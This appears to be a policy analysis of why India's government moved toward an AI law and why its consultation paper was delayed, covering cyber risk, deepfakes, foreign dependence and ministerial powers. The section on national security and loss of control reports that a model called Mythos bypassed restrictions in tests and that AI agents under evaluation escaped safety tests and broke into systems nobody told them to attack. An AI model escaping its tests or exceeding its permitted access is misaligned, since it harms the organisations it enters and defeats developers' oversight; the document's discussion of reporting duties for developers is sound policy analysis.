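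### The overdue paper

The one-month period ended on 8 November. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. Hindustan Times reported the delay alongside a new concern about encryption, the mathematics used to keep messages private and prove who sent them.

Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Indian authorities were already reacting to the wider concern. The government told Aadhaar and NPCI to upgrade their encryption immediately, and aimed to make the country's banking, telecom and defence networks safe from quantum computers by 2029, according to the Hindi news site Prabhasakshi (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Threat* (2026) noted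 that the Reserve Bank had set up a committee called Q-SAFE to look at stronger protection for financial transactions.

The ministry's excuse is believable. Officials who drafted a section on cybersecurity in October would have good reason to rewrite it in December. But companies will keep releasing stronger models, so the ministry could give the same excuse every month. The purpose of a consultation paper is to ask questions, so the ministry could have published one to ask how a law should deal with capabilities nobody has seen yet. Its planned replacement for the Information Technology Act has also long been stalled, which is another reason not to expect the paper soon.

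### What changed ministers' minds

Cyber risk best fits the timing of the government's shift. The government's alarm began in April, Vaishnaw called for a law in June, and Krishnan chose a cybersecurity event to say the time for one was getting right. The threat also became more concrete during the year. Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026) reported in October that the government was planning a review after a cluster of breaches. In its *Advisories*, CERT-In said on 20 November that it had found attackers using teams of AI agents against Indian companies, government bodies and universities. It said the agents searched for exposed systems, tried stolen credentials and studied software updates to identify the flaws they fixed.

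Not every attack should be blamed on AI. In the same notice, CERT-In separately addressed a wave of payment fraud that it did not attribute to AI, in which attackers altered business records so that ordinary approval procedures sent money to the wrong people. IBM's estimate that AI generated 26% of malicious breaches in India, which IAPP cites, also calls for some caution because IBM sells security products.

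This explanation has a larger problem. Hacking is already a crime in India, companies have to report breaches within six hours, and the Reserve Bank had shown that it could give banks orders, but none of these measures puts a duty on the company that builds the model. If cyber risk led to the plan for a law, the law should cover developers.

Vaishnaw devoted much of his attention on 8 October to deepfakes. He called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said people were finding them harder to recognise. Any bill will probably cover them at length. But they don't explain the change of position well, because the government had issued binding rules on them in February, and Krishnan had said in July that rules under existing law were adequate to deal with them. Courts were also ordering platforms to remove particular fakes. Vaishnaw may have talked about deepfakes because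 everyone in the audience had seen one, while few people understand software flaws.

The US order in June made dependence on foreign models much harder to ignore. It came so close to Vaishnaw's interview that the published dates don't show which was first. An Indian law can't make the US government share a model, though, and the obvious responses to a cut-off are to build models, buy chips and find more than one supplier. The October speech included a plan to secure 10,000 more GPUs. Dependence may even be a reason to regulate lightly, because India spent half the year asking Anthropic and the US government for access, and a developer facing heavy legal duties in India could release its models there later or not at all.

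Politics is the hardest explanation to test because politicians seldom give it as their reason. By September the heads of the leading AI companies wanted rules, which weakened the old argument that regulation would hold back innovation. Members of Parliament were asking whether chatbots qualified for legal protection as intermediaries, and three members had put forward bills on children's online safety.

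A new law could also give the ministry powers it has tried to use without one. In early July, citing the rules for intermediaries, it gave WhatsApp three days to explain why an optional username feature shouldn't lead to regulatory action, and asked the company not to launch the feature in India until their talks ended. IAPP reported that this raised questions about whether officials were turning those rules into a system for approving products before launch, as the ministry had tried to do for AI models in March 2024. Officials who have repeatedly sought this power might well welcome a law that grants it. There is no direct evidence that this motive shaped the AI plan, but it would be a good reason to read the bill's sections on ministerial discretion first.

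These explanations could all be true. Most likely, several groups already wanted a law for their own reasons, and Mythos made it difficult for ministers to keep saying it was too early for one.

### National security or loss of control?

The April alarm was about people misusing AI. The official account of the meeting refers to attackers using it to turn software flaws into weapons, which is a familiar kind of national security problem, even if the tool is new. The account doesn't mention that Mythos had itself bypassed restrictions in tests.

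The concern widened on 15 October, when CERT-In warned about two kinds of AI attacker, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). Criminals ran some of the agents, while others had got out of AI companies' own safety tests and entered systems that nobody had told them to attack. A later CERT-In notice called the second kind "unauthorised activity by AI agents under evaluation". An Indian government agency was now warning about a form of losing control of AI as a practical network security problem.

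The two kinds of intruder look much the same to a bank's security team, because both used old, well-known weaknesses and fixing these keeps either out. Lawmakers have more reason to distinguish them. The police can look for a criminal, but with a stray agent it is more useful to find out who ran the test, why the agent had a route to the internet, and how soon the company told anyone. CERT-In's advice helps the victims, but only duties on developers would deal with the cause.

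It is unclear from Vaishnaw's statements how far he shares this concern. When he put safety first on 8 October, he described it as safety in the use of AI and listed issues ranging from cybersecurity to psychological disorders. His call for human control two weeks later sounds closer to the fear of losing control. But "human oversight" can also mean that a clerk checks a decision about someone's rations before it takes effect, which addresses a different danger. Evidence up to early December suggests that the government is mainly concerned about national security and sees stray agents chiefly as another source of break-ins.

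### What the paper's text would show

The consultation paper should make the government's priorities much clearer than its speeches have. Some proposals would point fairly strongly to one concern:

| Proposal | Main concern it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Security audits and faster breach reports from banks and public bodies | Cyber risk |
| Developers must test whether agents obey limits, and report those that don't | Loss of control |
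| Stricter labels and takedown deadlines | Deepfakes |
| Local processing, or guarantees of continued supply, for critical services | Foreign dependence |
| Wide ministerial power to block products or content | Control over platforms and speech |

The paper will probably contain several of these, so readers will learn more from its penalties and definitions than from its headings. A section on loss of control would change little without a duty to report incidents. Developers' tests are the hardest case, because the most capable models come from companies abroad, and an agent can stray from its instructions during a test months before anyone in India can buy the model. A reporting duty that begins only when a company launches a product in India would miss those incidents.

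India could instead require foreign developers to report serious test failures as a condition of selling to its banks and government departments. The reports would give CERT-In warnings that it now gets mainly from companies' voluntary disclosures. But the government would be imposing this condition on companies like Anthropic while asking them for their best models, and it would have to decide whether the reports or the models mattered more.
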